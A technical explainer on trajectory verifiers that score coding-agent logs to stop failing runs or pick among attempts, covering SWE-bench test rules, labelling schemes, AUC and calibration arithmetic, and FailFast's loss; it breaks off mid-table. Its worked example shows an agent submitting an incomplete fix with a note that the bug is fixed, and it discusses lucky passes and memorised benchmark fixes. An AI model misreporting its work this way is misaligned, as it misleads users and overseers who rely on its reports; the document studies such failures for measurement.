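# Trajectory verifiers for coding agents: judging progress, stopping runs and choosing among attempts

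## Coding agents, their logs and the decisions a verifier serves

A coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads files, runs commands and changes code, checking the result of each step before taking the next. A trajectory verifier is a second model that reads the log of these steps and estimates the chance that the work will succeed. It is often much smaller than the agent's model, and it learns from logs of past work with known results. Developers can use the estimate to stop or intervene in an attempt that is going badly, or to choose among several finished attempts.

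### One run, turn by turn

Suppose a small Python library has a function that converts text such as "1h30m" to minutes. A user reports that "1h 30m", with a space, gives 60 instead of 90, both in Python and in the library's command-line tool. An agent receives this report and a copy of the code, and works as follows.

1. Read: it lists the folders. The output shows one file for durations and another for the command-line tool.
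2. Search: it looks for the pattern that matches hours and minutes, and finds a copy in each of the two files.
3. Edit: it changes the pattern in the durations file so that a space may follow the hours.
4. Test: it runs the existing tests for that file. All 14 pass.
5. Submit: it hands in the change with a note that the bug is fixed.

The command-line tool still returns 60, so the fix is incomplete. A careful reader of the log could have suspected this before reaching the end, because the search found two copies of the pattern and the agent changed only one.

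The report and the code make up the *task*. The five steps are one *run*, and the same agent could take quite different steps in another run at the same task. The *trajectory* is the written record of the run, with the reasoning, commands, edits and tool outputs in order. A *prefix* is the trajectory up to a given moment. Just after the edit, it holds three steps and no test result. The *policy model* is the language model that chose the steps. Because a model only produces text, a program called the *scaffold* gives it tools and carries out its commands. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used OpenHands, a scaffold that offers a command line and a file editor. The choice of scaffold changes the log a great deal. In *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of very long tasks, the model GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens (words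 or pieces of words) per run under one scaffold and 4.8 million under another.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes*, write a trajectory as a user's message *u* followed by alternating actions *a* and observations *o*. If *y* = 1 stands for a run that ends in success and *y* = 0 for one that fails, then a verifier's score after step *t* is an estimate of

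P(*y* = 1 | *u*, *a*₁, *o*₁, …, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ).

*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) traces a 31-round run on an issue in the astronomy library astropy. Across all the paper's runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, about 30% of rounds went into exploring the code, 34% into fixing it, 17% into validating the fix, and the rest into set-up and closing work.

### How tests decide success

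Much of the research on verifiers takes its definition of success from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), each task starts from an issue that the project's developers have already resolved with a fix that included tests. *Fail-to-pass tests* fail on the old code and pass after the fix. *Pass-to-pass tests* pass both before and after, and they catch damage to the rest of the program. The agent sees neither set. When it finishes, the evaluator applies its change and runs both sets, and the attempt succeeds only if every test passes. In the duration example, a hidden test of the command-line tool would be a fail-to-pass test, and it would still fail after the agent's edit. The 14 tests that the agent ran had also passed before the edit, so passing them again was weak evidence that the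 edit worked.

The rule is strict but not always fair. OpenAI had software developers screen the tasks before release, but later audited 138 that its model o3 did not solve consistently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports material flaws in 59.4% of those, or about 82 tasks, a sixth of the benchmark. One test imports a function by a name that the task description never mentions, so many valid solutions fail. The testing company Vals AI's results page, *SWE-bench Verified* (2026), shows Claude Opus 5 solving 97.0% of the tasks as of 1 September 2026. It failed only 15 tasks, so it must have passed at least 67 of the 82 flawed ones. That result fits OpenAI's other finding, that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording of some tasks, and so had seen them in training.

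Both problems matter for verifiers. Some runs that count as failures contain a correct fix, and an agent that solves 97% of the tasks leaves a verifier very few failures to learn from or catch. Experimenters therefore use weaker agents. The four policy models in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) solve between 48% and 67% of tasks.

### Why tests are not enough

The hidden tests exist because somebody had already fixed the bug, which isn't the case in live work. Projects have older tests, but these may not cover the new behaviour, and a user may care more about whether the change passes review. Wang and colleagues divided logs from real OpenHands users into 151,837 segments, each running from a user's request to the agent's declaration that it had finished. They could establish how much of the code remained in the final version for only 4% of the segments, and whether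 the project accepted the proposed change for 6%.

The other reason is that the number of tokens the policy model reads grows faster than the number of steps, because the scaffold sends it the whole history again at each step. If every step adds 2,000 tokens, the model reads 2,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens over a run of *n* steps, which is 110,000 for ten steps and 2.55 million for fifty. Stopping the fifty-step run at step 25 avoids about three quarters of that reading.

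Providers reduce the effect of this growth by caching the processed history and charging much less to reuse it. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026) therefore counts only the tokens that the model writes, arguing that input is cheap on a good platform. But in the bills that Bai and colleagues examined, there were so many cache reads that they were the largest expense in every phase of the work, even though an output token cost roughly 80 times as much as a token read from the cache.

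Failed runs also tend to be longer. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports an average of 697,700 tokens for unresolved tasks and 258,700 for resolved ones. This pattern doesn't hold for every agent. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of repairs that span several places in the code, Gemini-cli's failed attempts used more than five times the input of its successful ones, but another agent's failures used less new input than its successes. Part of the gap also arises because hard tasks take longer and fail more often. When *SWE-Marathon* ranked runs by token use within each task, the fifth that used the fewest tokens passed 11.3% of the time and the fifth that used the most passed 8.3%, a much smaller difference.

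Bai and colleagues found that models generally used more tokens on the 100 tasks that all eight of them failed than on the 230 that all eight solved, and they suggest that the models lack a reliable way to notice that a task is beyond them. The models also forecast their own token use poorly. Their forecasts were usually too low, and the correlation with actual use never exceeded 0.39. Although this tested forecasts of token use and not of success, it gives little reason to rely on an agent's own judgement about when to give up.

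### Stop, redirect, choose

A verifier that scores a prefix of a run, meaning the steps taken so far, can help decide when to stop. Software called a controller monitors the score and ends the run when the estimated chance of success falls too low. This avoids the remaining steps, but it can also end a run that would have succeeded.

The same low score can instead trigger a redirection, which may be a warning to the agent, a fresh start, or a switch to a stronger policy model. A false alarm may then do less harm because the task gets another chance, but the intervention takes extra resources and can spoil a good run. Correctly predicting failure therefore helps only if the intervention also works.

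Choosing happens after several attempts at the same task are complete, when the developer keeps the one with the highest score. Only the order of the scores matters, so a verifier that overrates every attempt by the same amount still picks the right one. If it were used to stop runs, the same verifier would let bad runs continue unless someone adjusted the threshold.

OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) presents one small model for all of these uses and reports a response time of about a second or less, which is fast enough for an interactive session. The paper uses "early stopping" to mean accepting the first finished attempt that scores above a threshold and making no more attempts, rather than ending a run midway.

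### Step limits, prompted judges and executed tests

Simpler rules can also end a run. A step limit stops it after a set number of steps, such as 100. A loop detector stops it when the agent repeats itself. Pan and colleagues count an agent as stuck when it repeats the same action three times in a row, and a 32-billion-parameter model did this on 29.4% of SWE-bench Verified tasks before they trained it further. Neither rule would have stopped the duration run, which took five different steps and failed.

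Wang and colleagues tested how much a verifier adds to counting steps. They compared FailFast, their verifier of 0.6 billion parameters, with a control that used only the number of steps, and allowed each to stop about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. With the policy model Qwen3.5-9B, both caught 34.7% of the failing runs, but FailFast caught them sooner and saved 15.7% of all tokens, compared with 10.9% for the control. With the stronger Qwen3.6-27B, FailFast also caught more of the failing runs, 30.5% compared with 19.8%. The number of steps alone therefore provides a good part of the signal that a run will fail, but much of that signal is available only late in the run.

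A developer could also use a large general-purpose model to judge a run from its log. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared a small trained monitor with six such judges that read the same stretches of each run. Training on past outcomes improved failure prediction at the first check from near chance to a useful level, and each check cost ten to a hundred times less than with any of the judges. The cost matters because a monitor may check a run many times.

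A test runs the code and checks the result, whereas a verifier predicts the result from the log, including the output of any tests the agent ran. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) points out that tests need good coverage to be accurate and return only pass or fail, so they cannot rank two failed runs. Tests are even less useful early in a run, because a fail-to-pass test fails until the fix is in place, whether the agent has started well or badly. But a verifier can be wrong about something that a test would settle in seconds. *R2E-Gym* (2025) combined the two and found that their strengths are complementary.

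### Measuring a verifier on ten runs

Suppose a verifier scores ten runs, six of which later succeed. It raises an *alarm*, a signal that the run will probably fail, whenever the score is below 0.6.

| Run | Score | Alarm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | no | success |
| B | 0.90 | no | success |
| C | 0.80 | no | success |
| D | 0.70 | no | failure |
| E | 0.65 | no | success |
| F | 0.55 | yes | success |
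| G | 0.50 | yes | failure |
| H | 0.40 | yes | success |
| I | 0.30 | yes | failure |
| J | 0.25 | yes | failure |

*Recall* is the share of failing runs that set off an alarm, here three of four (G, I and J), or 75%. *Precision* is the share of alarms that were correct, here three of five, or 60%. The *false-positive rate* is the share of successful runs that set off an alarm, here two of six (F and H), or 33%. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would remove both false alarms and raise precision to 100%, but recall would drop to 50%.

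*AUC*, short for area under the curve, does not depend on a threshold. It is the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the successful run has the higher score. Four failed and six successful runs give 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. Run D scores below three of the successful runs, G below five, and I and J below all six, so 20 pairs are in the right order and the AUC is 20/24, or 0.83. Random scoring would give about 0.5. If the ten runs come from different tasks, a high AUC may only mean that the verifier separates hard tasks from easy ones, a possibility that was central to a dispute in 2026.

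*Calibration* is how closely the scores match the frequency of success. Runs A to E have an average score of 0.80, and four of the five succeeded. Runs F to J average 0.40, and two of the five succeeded. On this small sample the verifier is well calibrated. Halving every score would leave the AUC at 0.83 but make the verifier poorly calibrated. Shum and colleagues give the example of a score of 0.9 that goes with only a 60% chance of being correct, which would mislead anyone who set a threshold by reading the score as a probability.

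Precision also depends on how often the agent fails, so it is hard to compare across agents. Take a verifier with a recall of 30% and a false-positive rate of 5%, close to what FailFast achieved on Qwen3.6-27B. If the agent succeeds in two thirds of its runs, about 75% of the alarms are correct. If the agent succeeded in 97% of its runs, the same verifier would produce 9 correct alarms and about 48 false ones per 1,000 runs, a precision of roughly 16%.

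### Early history

The method comes from mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a language model write 100 solutions to each school-level problem and trained a second model to recognise the correct ones, using only the final answer as the label. Picking the solution with the highest score helped about as much as making the original model 30 times larger. They also noted that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning, and that a verifier much smaller than the model it judged still worked, perhaps because it relied on coarse cues. In December 2024 Pan and colleagues applied the method to coding agents, training a verifier on 1,318 successful and 1,318 failed trajectories, labelled by tests. Using it to pick among up to 16 attempts raised the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved from 20.6% to 32.0%. In related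 work at the cloud company Nebius, *Guided Search Strategies in Non-Serializable Environments with Applications to Software Engineering Agents* (Zainullina, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) used a learned estimator to choose single steps as well as whole runs. OpenHands built a critic for finished attempts, and in 2026 trained a critic on logs from real users. FailFast and StopLoss applied the method to runs still in progress.

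## Turning logged runs into training labels

### Passed or failed

The simplest training label is the *outcome label*, which is 1 if the agent's final change passes the hidden tests and 0 if it doesn't. It needs no human judgement and works for any agent that leaves a log. Shum and colleagues collected more than 400,000 runs and labelled them this way. Only about 100,000 were usable, partly because many of the others were incomplete or contained broken tool calls. They also dropped every task that no run had solved, because such tasks typically have unfair tests or vague descriptions. This makes the labels cleaner, but it probably also removes some fair tasks that are simply too hard, where a verifier should learn to recommend stopping.

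The main weakness of the outcome label is that a run of fifty steps yields only one bit. To train a verifier on unfinished runs, a developer can cut each run into prefixes and give every prefix the label of the whole run. In the failed run on the duration bug, the prefix that ends with the search gets the label 0, although nothing had gone wrong by then. Other runs make the same search and succeed, so with enough data the verifier can learn what share of runs succeed after it. But this takes many runs, and the label doesn't directly identify the step that made this run fail.

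### Lucky passes and near misses

Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTLENS*, tried to measure how much the outcome label leaves out. They took 1,815 OpenHands runs by eight policy models on 47 SWE-bench Verified tasks, each with at least five successful runs. Their software classifies every step as exploration, implementation, verification or bookkeeping. The category can depend on when the step happens, so reading a file counts as exploration before the agent has edited it and as verification afterwards. The software then merges several successful runs of a task into a graph of known routes to a fix. A run scores well if it covers the steps on those routes and goes through the phases in a sensible order, and badly if it keeps going back or repeats a failed edit. No run contributes to the graph used to score it.

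By this measure, 20.2% of the 1,136 successful runs were "Ideal", 69.1% were "Solid" and 10.7% were "Lucky". Of the 122 lucky passes, 42 reached a fix by repeated trial and error, 41 seemed to contain only part of the fix, 19 were very short and skipped verification, and 5 explored at length without much focus. The remaining 15 took a valid approach that the other runs had not taken, so they were not lucky in the ordinary sense, and excluding them lowers the lucky share to 9.4%. The 41 partial fixes may not all be partial, because the software identifies them from the structure of the run, such as low overlap with other successful runs, rather than by running stronger tests on the patch.

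Among the 679 failing runs, 54.9% stayed close to a known successful route. Sahoo and colleagues call these partial failures and suggest that they are recoverable, but they infer this from the resemblance and did not test it by resuming the runs. AgentLens's scoring rule gives every successful run ten points for passing. Without those points, every lucky pass scores below 37 and every partial failure scores at least 40. The outcome label therefore ranks the 122 lucky passes above about 373 partial failures that followed a better process by AgentLens's own measure.

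Lucky passes matter less when training a verifier than when choosing runs for a policy model to imitate, because a label of 1 still correctly records the test result. They do make learning harder, because the verifier sees blind retries followed by success and orderly work followed by failure. How much this matters depends on which agent produced the logs, since lucky passes made up 0.5% of successful runs for Claude Opus 4.5 and 23.2% for GPT-4.1. Sahoo and colleagues propose using their process scores to select training data but leave the training comparison to future work, so it is still unknown whether these scores make better labels than test results.

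### Counting the tests that pass at each step

In FailFast, Wang and colleagues use a denser label, the fraction of the hidden tests that the code would pass at each step.

1. Start a fresh copy of the task's environment and replay the commands in the prefix.
2. Extract the changes to the code as a patch.
3. Run the benchmark's evaluator on the patch. Record the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that pass and, separately, the fraction of pass-to-pass tests.
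4. When a step makes no edit, or the patch is malformed, carry the last valid fractions forward.
5. When the agent reverts its changes, reset the fractions to their starting values, which are 0 for fail-to-pass tests and 1 for pass-to-pass tests.

Suppose the duration task has four fail-to-pass tests, two for the Python function and two for the command-line tool. A longer run at this task could produce these labels:

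| Step | Action | Fail-to-pass tests | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for the pattern | none pass | 0 |
| 2 | Correct the pattern in the durations file | 2 of 4 pass | 0.5 |
| 3 | Run the existing tests | no edit, carry forward | 0.5 |
| 4 | Patch the command-line tool for one of its two cases | 3 of 4 pass | 0.75 |
| 5 | Revert all changes | reset | 0 |
| 6 | Put one corrected pattern in a shared file | 4 of 4 pass | 1 |
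| 7 | Submit | no edit, carry forward | 1 |

The original five-step run would have ended at 0.5 with an outcome label of 0. A run that never touched the right file would also get an outcome label of 0, so only the fraction distinguishes the two.

The fraction stays at 0 until the first useful edit, so an agent that has just found the cause gets the same label as one that is searching the wrong folder. If a task has only one fail-to-pass test, the label can only be 0 or 1. The fraction can also fall while the work is improving, as at step 5, where the agent gives up a piecemeal fix for a better one. Computing it requires hidden tests and an environment that can run them, but FailFast needs these only in training. The fractions are never part of the verifier's input, so it can monitor runs on tasks that have no hidden tests.

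Wang and colleagues trained verifiers for the policy model Qwen3.5-9B with and without the extra labels. With false alarms limited to 5% of successful runs, the fail-to-pass labels raised the share of failing runs caught from 35.5% to 41.7%, or about 16 more of the 259 failing runs in the test. At a limit of 10% the gain was only 0.4 points, and at 25% the verifier without the labels did slightly better, catching 72.2% compared with 70.3%. The labels therefore gave a meaningful benefit only when false alarms had to be rare, and this result comes from a single policy model. Adding the pass-to-pass fraction lowered the share caught at the 5% limit to 37.8%, and the final version of FailFast leaves it out. That fraction starts at 1 and changes only when the agent breaks something, which may be why it adds so little.

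### Executing the alternative

A rise in the fraction shows that the code has improved, but it doesn't show whether a different step would have done better. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, answer that question by executing the different step. After a run ends, their software picks up to four steps, favouring those where the policy model was uncertain and those that changed files. It restores the code and the conversation to the moment before each chosen step, has the model take another action there, and lets it continue to the end. The hidden tests then judge both results:

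value of the step = result of the actual run − result of the alternative run.

In the duration run, the agent edited one file at step 3 and the run failed. If the alternative branch edits both files and passes, the value of the original edit is 0 − 1 = −1. If the alternative also fails, the value is 0.

A single comparison is a noisy label because the policy model makes random choices after the chosen step. Suppose the agent's action leads to success 60% of the time and the alternative 40% of the time. The comparison gives +1 with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and −1, which is the wrong sign, with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. In the remaining 48% of cases, the two results are equal and the value is 0. The value averages 0.2 over many comparisons, which is the correct difference.

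Li and colleagues used these values to train a 14-billion-parameter policy model, not a verifier. It solved 41.7% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 36.7% for a model trained on outcome labels for the same number of hours on the same hardware. So the values carry information about individual steps that the final result alone doesn't. Using one alternative per run gave a gain of 2.2 points, and using sixteen alternatives gave little more than using four.

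The alternative branches took 133 of the 321 GPU-hours used for the full training. In a smaller experiment, the advantage over outcome labels disappeared once replay took somewhere between two and four times as much computation as it actually did. The method also needs environments that can be restored exactly, and Li and colleagues kept only tasks that behaved consistently over three reruns. A developer could use the same comparisons to label steps for a verifier, and would need to run them only once, but this experiment doesn't test how well that would work.

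### Merged pull requests and surviving code

None of these labels is available when an agent works on an unsolved problem for a real user. The closest substitute for a test result is what happens to the code afterwards. For the OpenHands critic, Wang and colleagues start from pull requests, which are proposals to add a set of changes to a project. If the project merges the pull request, every segment that contributed to it gets the label 1.

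This merge label is easy to collect but crude. Several conversations can contribute to one pull request, and the user may undo the agent's work or push a correction before the merge, so a segment whose code the user threw away still gets a 1. A good change can also go unmerged because no reviewer was available.

*Code survival* assigns credit more finely. For a segment *s*, let *C* be the set of commits (saved sets of changes) that the agent made in that segment. Then

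survival(*s*) = (lines from *C* that remain in the final merged change) / (all lines that *C* added or modified).

Suppose a segment produced two commits. The first added 80 lines, of which 60 remain in the merged change. The second added 20 lines, all of which the user later removed. The segment's survival is (60 + 0)/(80 + 20) = 0.6, and its merge label is 1.

The calculation depends on knowing which segment made which commit. Wang and colleagues search the tool outputs for the messages git prints when it creates a commit, and for commits that name OpenHands as co-author. They match these with the commits in the pull request and leave the segment unlabelled if the evidence is ambiguous. This makes the labels more accurate but scarcer. 5,349 segments have a survival label, compared with 9,750 with a merge label. After they set aside test data, 4,266 survival labels remained for training.

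Survival is an imperfect sign of correctness, because a maintainer may rewrite correct code to suit the project's style, and a bug may survive because nobody noticed it. Still, some evidence suggests that survival correlates with quality. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter coding model on 3,673 segments whose code had survived in full, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 46.6% to 50.4%. Training on the same number of randomly chosen segments gave a score of 46.2%.

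A developer must also decide how to turn the fraction into a label. The example segment, with a survival of 0.6, counts as a success if the cut-off is one half and as a failure if only complete survival counts. On real-world segments, critics that also learned from the rubrics described below reached an AUC of 0.69 when success required complete survival and 0.54 when the cut-off was one half. Training the critic to predict the fraction itself gave 0.51, which is close to chance.

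### Critic Rubrics

Only 4% of segments have survival labels. To learn from the rest, Wang and colleagues defined 24 features, the *Critic Rubrics*, which an annotator can assess from the conversation alone. Thirteen concern the agent's behaviour, such as misunderstanding the user's intention, skipping reasonable tests, repeating a failed action three or more times, or adding things nobody requested. Nine concern the user's next message, including its overall tone and whether it contains a correction, a complaint or a request to undo the work. The other two record infrastructure problems and distinguish outside failures from those the agent caused.

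OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4 read a sample of conversations and benchmark runs and proposed patterns that distinguish good ones from bad. Human experts then merged, split and redefined these patterns until the list stopped changing. o3 also did the annotation. It is instructed to mark a problem only when it can point to specific evidence, and to leave it unmarked when in doubt. In the duration run, it could reasonably mark insufficient testing, because the agent never tried the command-line tool.

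Wang and colleagues show o3, the annotator, only the segment and the user's next message, if there is one. They withhold the pull request's fate, the survival label and anything else produced later, because an annotator that knew a project had rejected a change might find faults to match, and the rubric labels would then repeat the outcome. The user's message can still nearly reveal the result, as when the user writes "undo that". But the critic reads only the segment, so it has to learn which kinds of work tend to lead to such replies.

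For each feature, Wang and colleagues then compared the success rates of segments with and without it. The table gives the difference in percentage points for several features. Features of the user's reply do not apply to the benchmarks, which have no user replies.

| Feature | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym | Real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood intention | −25 | −16 | −5 |
| Incomplete implementation | −21 | −21 | +1 |
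| Insufficient testing | −21 | −14 | −1 |
| Loop behaviour | −20 | −19 | +6 |
| Insufficient debugging | −18 | −15 | +2 |
| User asks to remove or revert work | n/a | n/a | −13 |

These features are strong signs of failure on the benchmarks, but most of the effects nearly vanish in real use. The differences for incomplete implementation, testing and debugging are too small to distinguish from zero, while the difference for loops is statistically significant but has the wrong sign. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker pattern to noisy labels and the difficulty of assigning credit in multi-turn conversations. A user who sees unfinished code can ask for the rest, and if the project accepts the result, the flawed segment may get some of the credit. Another possibility is that the rubrics describe what matters for passing tests better than what matters to users. We can't tell from the data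 which explanation is right.

Rubrics also had a mixed effect on the critic's predictions for real-world segments. Adding them to survival labels raised the AUC from 0.65 to 0.69, but adding them to merge labels lowered it from 0.64 to 0.58. The paper cites the 0.69 and the 0.58 to support its preference for survival labels over merge labels, but the two were nearly equal without rubrics, and each critic was tested on its own kind of label. The evidence for rubrics is stronger for choosing among finished attempts, where they helped with both kinds of label.

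The accuracy of o3's annotations is less clear. The trained critic reproduced them with an average AUC of 0.78, so they are consistent enough to learn, but a human reviewer might still disagree with them.

### Pairs of runs at the same task

Even the large benchmark effects do not prove that skipping tests or debugging causes failure, because a hard task can lead to both poor debugging and a failed run. Every label that compares runs across tasks has the same problem.

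A verifier can get a high AUC by recognizing easy tasks, without learning anything about how the agent works. Suppose an agent makes eleven runs at an easy task and succeeds ten times, then makes eleven runs at a hard task and succeeds once. A verifier that reads only the task description gives every easy run the same high score and every hard run the same low one. With 11 successes and 11 failures, there are 121 pairs of one success and one failure. The verifier ranks 100 of them correctly, because the success is an easy run and the failure a hard one. It ranks one pair wrongly, because the success is the hard run. The other 20 pairs are ties, which count as half, so the AUC is (100 + 10)/121, or 0.91.

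Those 20 ties are the pairs in which both runs had the same task. The description, repository and hidden tests are identical within each pair, so a verifier can rank the two runs correctly only by using differences between the runs themselves. Training on such pairs rewards it for finding those differences. In FailFast, Wang and colleagues pair prefixes of successful and failed runs on the same task, matched by how far each run has got, in tenths. Without this matching, the verifier could compare an early prefix with a late one and learn only that long runs tend to fail.

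Same-task pairs exist only for tasks with both successful and failed runs, so an agent that nearly always succeeds supplies very few. They also don't prevent FailFast's score from reflecting task difficulty, because FailFast uses them alongside outcome labels from all tasks. Difficulty is useful for estimating a run's chance of success, but it can mislead someone who takes the score as evidence about the agent's work.

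### How many runs, and which ones

Three runs of a task give at most two pairs of a success and a failure, whereas eleven can give thirty. Wang and colleagues trained versions of FailFast on three, six and eleven runs of each of their 350 training tasks. For the policy model Qwen3.6-27B, with false alarms limited to 15% of successful runs, these versions caught 49.7%, 48.5% and 58.1% of failing runs, respectively. They attribute the improvement at eleven runs to the greater variety of failures in the data. With false alarms limited to 5%, the gain was only about one point.

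Shum and colleagues ran the most detailed experiments on training data for verifiers of finished runs. They tested each verifier on 32 runs for each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. As the number of attempts to choose from grew, verifiers trained on more than 20,000 examples generally chose better, while those trained on fewer than 5,000 could choose worse. They explain that each extra attempt may be a kind of run the verifier doesn't recognize, and a single wrong run with a very high score is enough to spoil the choice. The OpenHands data has 4,266 survival labels, which is also fewer than 5,000. The settings differ too much for a direct comparison, but the small number of labels helps explain why the rubrics were worth the effort.

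Beyond about 25,000 training examples, the verifier's choices among attempts improved little, but its calibration kept improving. Shum and colleagues measure calibration by sorting the scores into ten bands and taking the gap between the average score and the actual success rate in each. The *calibration error* is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of runs in each band. It was 0.481 for a verifier trained on 500 examples, so its scores were off by about 48 percentage points on average. With 100,000 examples, the error was about a seventh of that. A developer who only needs to rank attempts can therefore stop collecting data sooner than one who wants to read the score as a probability.

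The balance of successes and failures also matters mainly for calibration. With the total amount of data fixed, Shum and colleagues tried ratios from two successes per failure to one success per eight failures:

| Successes to failures | AUC, Flash | Calibration error, Flash | AUC, Max | Calibration error, Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2:1 | 0.805 | 0.080 | 0.755 | 0.121 |
| 1:1 | 0.782 | 0.132 | 0.734 | 0.157 |
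| 1:2 | 0.789 | 0.235 | 0.736 | 0.371 |
| 1:4 | 0.789 | 0.185 | 0.742 | 0.299 |
| 1:8 | 0.778 | 0.349 | 0.738 | 0.541 |

Flash and Max are two versions of the policy model Qwen3-Coder. The AUC changes by less than 0.03 in either column, but the calibration error more than quadruples. Much of this increase probably reflects base rates. At 1:8, only 11% of the verifier's training examples are successes, whereas Max succeeds in 67% of its runs, and the 56-point gap is close to the measured error of 0.541. Base rates cannot be the whole explanation, since Flash succeeds in about half its runs but 2:1 still works better for it than 1:1. Shum and colleagues chose 2:1, the highest ratio they could test with the successful runs they had. For picking one of 32 attempts by Max, however, 1:4 did slightly better, at 71.8% compared with 71.0%.

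They also compared training on runs by the policy model under test, runs by Claude Sonnet 4, and a mixture of the two. The mixture gave the highest AUC for both versions of Qwen3-Coder, 0.804 for Flash and 0.751 for Max, although for Max it led to slightly worse choices among attempts. The case for mixing collections of tasks is weaker. For Flash, training on SWE-rebench alone, one of their collections, gave an AUC of 0.814, and adding two others lowered it to 0.807. The additions reduced the calibration error a little, from 0.076 to 0.067, and allowed a larger training set.

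## How a verifier reads a run and produces a score

### Fitting a long run into the input

A language model's *context window* is the maximum number of tokens it can read at once. Most verifiers before SWE-RM had a window of about 32,000 tokens. Shum and colleagues found that only 12.5% of their runs fitted into that, while 88.3% fitted into 64,000 tokens and 99.5% into 128,000. They gave SWE-RM a window of 256,000 tokens, which was enough for every run. A run that doesn't fit gets no score, so a developer choosing among several attempts will miss one that is correct but too long. SWE-RM's choices improved with each increase in the window.

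FailFast works with far less text. Wang and colleagues cap its input at 4,096 tokens, or roughly 14,000 characters, which keeps each check cheap. The input contains:

- the text of the issue;
- the last eight steps, each with the agent's reasoning, its command and the output;
- the latest step that produced a patch, even if it is more than eight steps old.

Each step also carries tags for the type of error, if any, and for whether the agent tested its own work. If the text is too long, the software first shortens the tool outputs, then drops steps from the window.

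FailFast therefore loses most of the early history. Suppose an agent is still working on the duration bug at step 10. Its search at step 2 showed that the faulty pattern occurs in two files, but the window now covers only steps 3 to 10. Unless the agent mentions the second file again, the verifier can't tell that the fix is incomplete.

Wang and colleagues tested how much each part of FailFast's input contributes. With Qwen3.6-27B as the policy model and false alarms limited to 15% of successful runs, FailFast caught 58.1% of failing runs with the full input, 48.5% without the issue, and 44.9% without the recent steps. The recent steps mattered much less with Qwen3.5-9B and a 5% limit, where FailFast caught 39.8% of failing runs with them and 39.0% without them.

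Adding a summary of the whole run, with its phases and counts of loops and backtracking, generally did not help. This suggests that losing the early history does little harm, but such a summary would not have preserved the search result in the duration example. A window of sixteen steps did better than one of eight at the 5% limit for both policy models, by 4.6 and 6.6 percentage points, but worse at several looser limits. Wang and colleagues kept eight because sixteen would double the cost of the input without reliably improving results.

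Wang and colleagues give the OpenHands critic a window of 64,000 tokens and remove the beginning of any segment that is too long. Most segments fit, since the average has 38,000 tokens and one in ten has more than 69,000. The rest lose their opening, which normally contains the user's request. The critic can still judge whether the later work was orderly and well tested, but it may have trouble judging whether the work was what the user wanted. Agents often restate the request as they go, which would reduce the problem.

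### One token or several numbers

SWE-RM's input ends with the agent's patch and the question of whether the agent resolved the request, to be answered YES or NO. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Shum and colleagues take the logarithms of the probabilities of YES and NO, *l*ᵧ and *l*ₙ, and compute

score = exp(*l*ᵧ) / (exp(*l*ᵧ) + exp(*l*ₙ)).

If YES has a probability of 0.60 and NO has 0.20, with the remaining 0.20 spread over irrelevant tokens, the score is 0.60/(0.60 + 0.20) = 0.75. Training uses ordinary next-token prediction to make the correct answer for each labelled run more probable.

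*LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) applies a similar idea to a graded scale, using a general model without further training. The score is the sum of each possible rating multiplied by its probability. If the model gives ratings of 3 and 4 a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 3.5, whereas a printed rating would have to be 3 or 4. On a scale with only 0 and 1, this gives SWE-RM's formula.

A verifier can also produce numbers without going through words. Before a model predicts a token, it has turned the preceding text into a long list of numbers, the *hidden state* *h*. A *head* is a small set of extra weights, *w* and *b*, that turns this list into one number:

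*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*, and probability = σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*s*)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. FailFast has three heads on the hidden state of the last token. They predict the final result, the fraction of fail-to-pass tests that pass, and the fraction of pass-to-pass tests that pass. The OpenHands critic predicts success and all 24 rubric features in one pass.

All the heads use the same hidden state, so training one can improve another. This is how the OpenHands critic learns from segments that have rubric annotations but no survival label. FailFast provides a cleaner test. When Wang and colleagues added the fail-to-pass labels, they measured the gain at the 5% limit using the success head alone, so the improvement must have come through the shared part of the model.

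### FailFast's loss, term by term

A *loss* is the number that training tries to reduce. FailFast's loss uses cross-entropy, which measures how far a predicted probability *p* is from a target *y*:

CE(*p*, *y*) = −*y* ln *p* − (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*).

With the weights that Wang and colleagues chose, the full loss is

*L* = CE(σ(*s*), *y*) + 0.5 CE(*f̂*, *f*) + 0 CE(*ĝ*, *g*) − 0.25 ln σ(*s*₊ − *s*₋).

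Here *y* is the final result of the run, *f* and *g* are the fractions of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests that pass, and *f̂* and *ĝ* are the verifier's predictions of them. In the last term, *s*₊ and *s*₋ are the raw scores of the successful and failed prefixes in a pair from the same task.

In the failed run on the duration bug, two of the four fail-to-pass tests would pass just after the edit, so *f* = 0.5. The run fails, so *y* = 0. Suppose the verifier gives this prefix (the run up to and including the edit) a raw score of 0.4 and predicts *f̂* = 0.3, and gives the matching prefix of a successful run a raw score of −0.6.

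| Term | Prediction and target | Loss | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final result | σ(0.4) = 0.60, target 0 | 0.913 | 1 | 0.913 |
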